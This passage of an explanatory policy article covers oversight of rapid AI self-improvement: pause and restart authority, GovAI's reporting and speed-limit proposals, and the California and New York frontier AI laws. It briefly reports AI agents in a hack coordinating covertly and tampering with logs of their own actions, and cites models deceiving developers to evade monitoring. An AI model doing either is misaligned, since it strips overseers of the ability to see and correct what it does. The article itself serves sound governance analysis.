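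Noah Giansiracusa, an academic quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, saw "zero chance" of a slowdown and doubted that Elon Musk would take part. Musk responded favourably to Amodei's September essay, as did Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Their responses commit them to nothing, so Giansiracusa may still be right about what companies would do. But outright refusal by one of the main developers is no longer the obstacle it seemed in June.

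### Who can stop and who can restart

For now, the authority to stop belongs mostly to the companies. Their leaders decide whether to delay a training run or restrict a model, and their safety policies describe what powers their boards have. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected to leaving the pace of AI to people in Amodei's position, even if their concern is genuine, because Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. The American government has already intervened. Export controls took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 out of use for several weeks in 2026, and officials made OpenAI delay the full launch of GPT-5.6, according to Fortune. Those interventions restricted access to finished models. The November proposal would also let the authorities stop a training run that nobody outside the company would otherwise know about.

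A company could give several people the power to stop a run. Suppose the heads of research, security and safety each have this power, and each would recognise a real danger 60% of the time. If their judgements were independent, at least one of them would act in about 94% of real emergencies. If each also had a 5% chance of overreacting to a harmless event, the company would stop needlessly in about 14% of such events. In practice they would all look at the same dashboard and often make the same mistakes, so both figures are probably too high.

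The power to restart should be narrower than the power to pause, because pressure to resume grows as rivals catch up and customers complain. A company could require its chief executive and its head of safety to agree, after an outside evaluator has reviewed the evidence. Before the pause, it should also write down what has to change before work resumes, such as fixing a particular security weakness or passing a test the last model failed. Without written conditions, one developer in a shared pause could resume as soon as it decided it was ready, and the rest would probably follow within days.

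Anthropic's own delay leaves that decision with the company. In January, its leaders will judge whether their progress on safety and security is good enough to begin pretraining a model their investors are waiting for.

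## What governments and outside evaluators can do

Most of the evidence that Anthropic's leaders will weigh in January is on the company's own computers, and so are its strongest models. Other frontier developers are in the same position. They use new models for their own research before anyone outside has access, so a company could automate most of that research without any government knowing.

GovAI's paper on the intelligence explosion, published on 28 September 2026, proposes ways to close this gap. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. According to Stan's *The window for action may close* (2026), they wrote in a personal capacity, so their support doesn't commit their employers to anything.

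The paper gives policymakers three priorities: finding out how far companies have automated AI research, developing ways to steer and constrain an intelligence explosion, and preparing society for its effects. Governments would have to do this before an explosion begins, because progress during one would outpace normal policymaking. The paper offers most of the measures as options to "consider" and doesn't include numbers or draft rules for them, so much of the difficult work remains.

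### Seeing inside the companies

GovAI suggests requiring companies to send standard reports to governments and outside auditors. The table groups the main items by the question they would help answer.

| Question | What a company would report |
|---|---|
| Is an explosion likely? | How it divides research spending between people, experiments and AI systems that do research; how much compute, data and long training runs hold it back |
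| Has one begun? | The share of research contributions that come from AI; how fast its algorithms become more efficient |
| Do people still have control? | Where AI systems influence important research decisions, who oversees them, and incidents involving internal models |

Companies would need to use the same definitions. Anthropic measures the share of work that Claude leads (26%), while OpenAI estimates how often agents finish a task without help (46%), so the two figures can't be used to tell which company has automated more.

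The reports would also have to be frequent. If they arrive every three months and a surge begins at a random moment, the next report is six weeks away on average. At four times the normal pace, the company would make six months of ordinary progress in that time. An evaluator who checked the company's dashboard every week would see the first figures after three or four days on average, or about two weeks of ordinary progress, but might need longer to be sure what the figures meant.

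This is a strong argument for embedded evaluators, who would work inside the company permanently. GovAI compares them to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors and to the federal office that supervises national banks. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, but only with the company's consent, and Anthropic could redact the findings. An evaluator with a legal right of entry could stay even if the company disliked the findings, and could tell the government things that would be unsafe to publish. GovAI also suggests having independent experts test models before companies use them internally.

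Evaluators who spend years inside a company may begin to think like its staff, or hope to join them. A regulator could reduce this risk by rotating evaluators between companies and temporarily barring them from taking jobs at any company they have inspected.

Governments and outside evaluators also need reliable tests. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates frontier models, warned in November that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026)). An evaluator may therefore be able to confirm that a company followed its procedures, but not that its model is safe.

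### What the law requires now

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Under the statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, a developer has 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident". Four kinds of event qualify:

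- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe

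The law would not require a company to report a capability surge, even if its models started improving ten times as fast, as long as nobody was hurt and no model deceived the company.

Even a serious break-in may not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53, California's AI safety law. About 1,200 OpenAI agents took part in the Hugging Face hack, coordinating through a makeshift message board and trying to tamper with the records of what they had done. California said the hack didn't meet the threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the hack it asked the state to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

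A much lower reporting threshold would create a different problem, the volume of reports. OpenAI and Anthropic have been investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic (Olson, 2026, *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*). Most aren't known to have caused real-world harm. If companies reported 20,000 a year and an official spent an hour on each, the work would take about eleven full-time staff. It would be more practical to require individual reports of escapes and unauthorised access, and only totals for the rest.

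California might still learn of a surge in other ways. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. They must also publish a safety framework and comply with it. If the framework includes a threshold for automated research, a company that ignores it could be breaking the law. But the company can change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. None of these duties requires a company to report how fast its models are improving.

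*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the campaign group ARI, argues that California has no systematic way to verify compliance with the law. It predicts that enforcement will depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to implementing the law, calls SB 53 a critical first step but concludes that California needs better ways to evaluate models, more information about serious incidents, and a response to recursive self-improvement.

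New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments in March that aligned it with California's law, according to the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The table's details on New York's reporting rules come from IRMI, an insurance publisher.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
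| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened |
| Incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on a schedule the developer chooses | Every three months, or on a schedule the state accepts |
| Surge with no accident | No direct duty to report | Probably no direct duty to report |

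New York's RAISE Act allows fines of up to $1 million for a developer's first violation and $3 million for each later one. These fines are small for a frontier developer, since leaving 50,000 chips idle for two days costs more than the largest one. The state's Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules under the act and might use it to ask for measures of acceleration. However, the final version omits the outside audits that earlier drafts required (MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

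According to GovAI, the European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI and the two American state laws are among the reporting frameworks that either cover internal AI research inadequately or don't specify which indicators companies must report. Developers in Europe may therefore have no clearer duty than those in California to report a capability surge in which nothing has gone wrong.

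The state laws may not last in their current form. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they think impede a "minimally burdensome national standard" (DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025)). If those challenges succeed before Congress passes a replacement, the government could know even less about internal models than it does now.

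### Limiting the speed

GovAI's most ambitious proposal is a cap on how much capabilities may grow in a given period, which its summary calls a speed limit. The paper doesn't specify a number or a way to measure growth. A limit of twice the normal pace, for example, would allow effective compute to grow ninefold every six months, since it grows ninefold in Anthropic's example of a normal year. But METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration was close to twofold, with a wide margin of error on both sides. With that evidence, neither a regulator nor the company could prove whether the company had broken the limit.

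The limit would be easier to apply before training. A rule could require six months between frontier models and allow each one at most nine times the effective compute of the last. Evaluators could count the chips the company planned to use. To measure software improvements, they could check how much compute the company's new methods need to train a small model to a fixed level of performance. This would still miss large gains from post-training, so they would also have to test the finished model.

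A speed limit could also protect whoever is ahead. If each company may scale up only ninefold from its own last model, a company six months behind can never catch up while the leader scales at the maximum rate. Regulators could avoid this by letting other companies train up to the level of the best model that evaluators have approved. That would preserve competition but also let more companies reach dangerous levels at about the same time.

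GovAI also wants governments to work with companies and data-centre operators on ways to pause particular research jobs. Shutting down a whole data centre could cut off customers unconnected to the surge. Operators would need to know in advance which jobs were AI research and have a way to check that an order to stop was genuine.

Governments could also require companies to run some automated research on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the outside. This would protect against escape and theft but wouldn't slow the research.

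### Crisis lines and new institutions

Anthropic's agenda raises the question of what an AI equivalent of the Cold War hotline would look like but doesn't answer it. A line from a company to its government would need an official who could answer at any hour, understand the call and reach someone with the power to act. SB 53 lets a developer report an imminent danger to any appropriate authority, including the police. Calling the police makes sense if people are about to get hurt, but an officer wouldn't know how to respond to a report that a company's training software had suddenly improved.

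A direct phone line between governments would mainly prevent misunderstandings, especially when one country seemed about to gain a decisive lead. GovAI suggests that countries share information about incidents, agree on when to report early warning signs, and say in advance how they would respond to a rival's surge. If one government told another that a company had paused its training, the other might not believe it, but the call could still help if both sides wanted to avoid a conflict. In RAND's Robot Insurgency game, an early call to Beijing might have helped players decide whether China was an enemy or a partner.

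The United States has created a body that could run such lines. On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). It reports to the president and his chief of staff. Its stated purpose is to keep America ahead in AI while protecting Americans' interests, and it will consult companies, consumer groups and religious organisations, among others (ABC News, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026).

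The task force had formally adopted its charter by mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). It started with a 120-day clock, running until about mid-February 2027, and told AI companies to report incidents. It warned them that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Companies now have a contact for reporting incidents, but the warning lacks the deadlines and penalties that a law could set. The week before the announcement, AI executives had signed a voluntary accord that would largely leave the companies to police themselves.

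Britain's plans concentrate on an international agreement. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will try to negotiate as president of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in
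- developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents
- independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors

No country has agreed to the compact yet, and none of the guardrails limits how fast AI may improve. Burnham has announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and the AI Security Institute will publish details of proposed standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. Britain wants international agreement before it passes its own AI law (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). That could produce rules that work across borders, but British officials may go without new legal powers over AI companies while the talks last.

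Two days before the announcement, Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind about the pace of progress and what governments should do. Such conversations are useful, but they depend on busy people agreeing to talk. In an emergency, a duty officer with an agreed procedure would be more dependable.

### Preparations that can't wait

GovAI's third priority is preparing society. The paper recommends emergency plans for a loss of control, conflict between countries, large-scale job losses, and major cyberattacks or biological incidents. A useful plan would name the officials who may act and confirm that they have the legal power to do so. The paper also recommends bringing AI into government work safely and funding medical defences against biological threats.

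MacAskill and Moorhouse accepted that it makes sense to leave some of these problems to future AI systems, since capable systems may soon do years of research in weeks. This fails when a problem arrives, or the opportunity to act disappears, before AI systems are good enough and trusted enough to help.

Some problems can't be left for more advanced AI to help solve. The clearest example is preventing a small group from using AI to seize power, because that group would then control the AI that was supposed to help. MacAskill and Moorhouse also wanted people to start early on governing space and on deciding how to treat digital beings that might deserve moral consideration. Countries may find it easier to agree on how to share the resources of space before they know who will be able to reach them first. Officials also need practice with AI advice before a crisis, or they may ignore good advice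 or trust bad advice.

Some preparations take a long time. New York's law will take effect about 18 months after the legislature passed it. A company progressing at four times the normal pace would make six years of normal progress in that time. AI could draft a bill in minutes, but legislators would still have to negotiate it and vote.

### The risks of government involvement

David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture could apply to the GovAI paper too, since several of its authors work for companies that the rules would cover. Experts also move between policy work, AI companies and government. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives incident reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. These ties don't make the proposals wrong, and the government needs people who understand the technology, but they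 are a good reason to prefer rules that inconvenience the leading companies. Requiring detailed reports from the largest developers does that, while requiring an expensive licence for everyone would mostly hurt smaller rivals.

Governments could also abuse these powers. GovAI warns that badly designed rules could let a government slow down every company except the one it favours. The danger is greater if the officials who receive the companies' secrets answer only to the head of government, as the American task force does. One safeguard would be to send the same reports to an independent regulator and a legislative committee. GovAI also suggests giving citizens and different branches of government access to AI good enough to detect and challenge the state's unlawful uses of AI.

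The reports would be worth stealing. SB 53 limits access to reports on internal use to staff who need them and exempts those reports from public-records requests, but government networks aren't always secure. In November, hackers attacked Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, apparently with the help of AI tools. A regulator can limit the damage from a theft by asking companies to report results instead of methods. A thief who learned that a company's software became 29% more efficient in three weeks would not know how to copy the improvement. Embedded evaluators could read the more sensitive documents on site.

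The hardest question is how far to regulate based on a forecast that may be wrong. Toner and colleagues noted that some observers see AI tools in research as mundane, like spreadsheets replacing paper. *Trust but Verify* describes how regulating too early may entrench bad policies, while waiting too long may leave people unprotected.

Some measures would do far more harm than others if they turned out to be mistaken. If an explosion never comes, a reporting duty will have taken some staff time and produced useful data about AI. A speed limit set at twice the normal pace would rarely apply if progress stayed normal, but a mistaken one could delay medical advances. Requiring reports first therefore makes sense, as does preparing stronger powers that officials can use only after specific evidence appears.

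By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer in the state's law. Its recommendations could change which companies the law covers, but the department doesn't have to consider whether those companies should report a capability surge.
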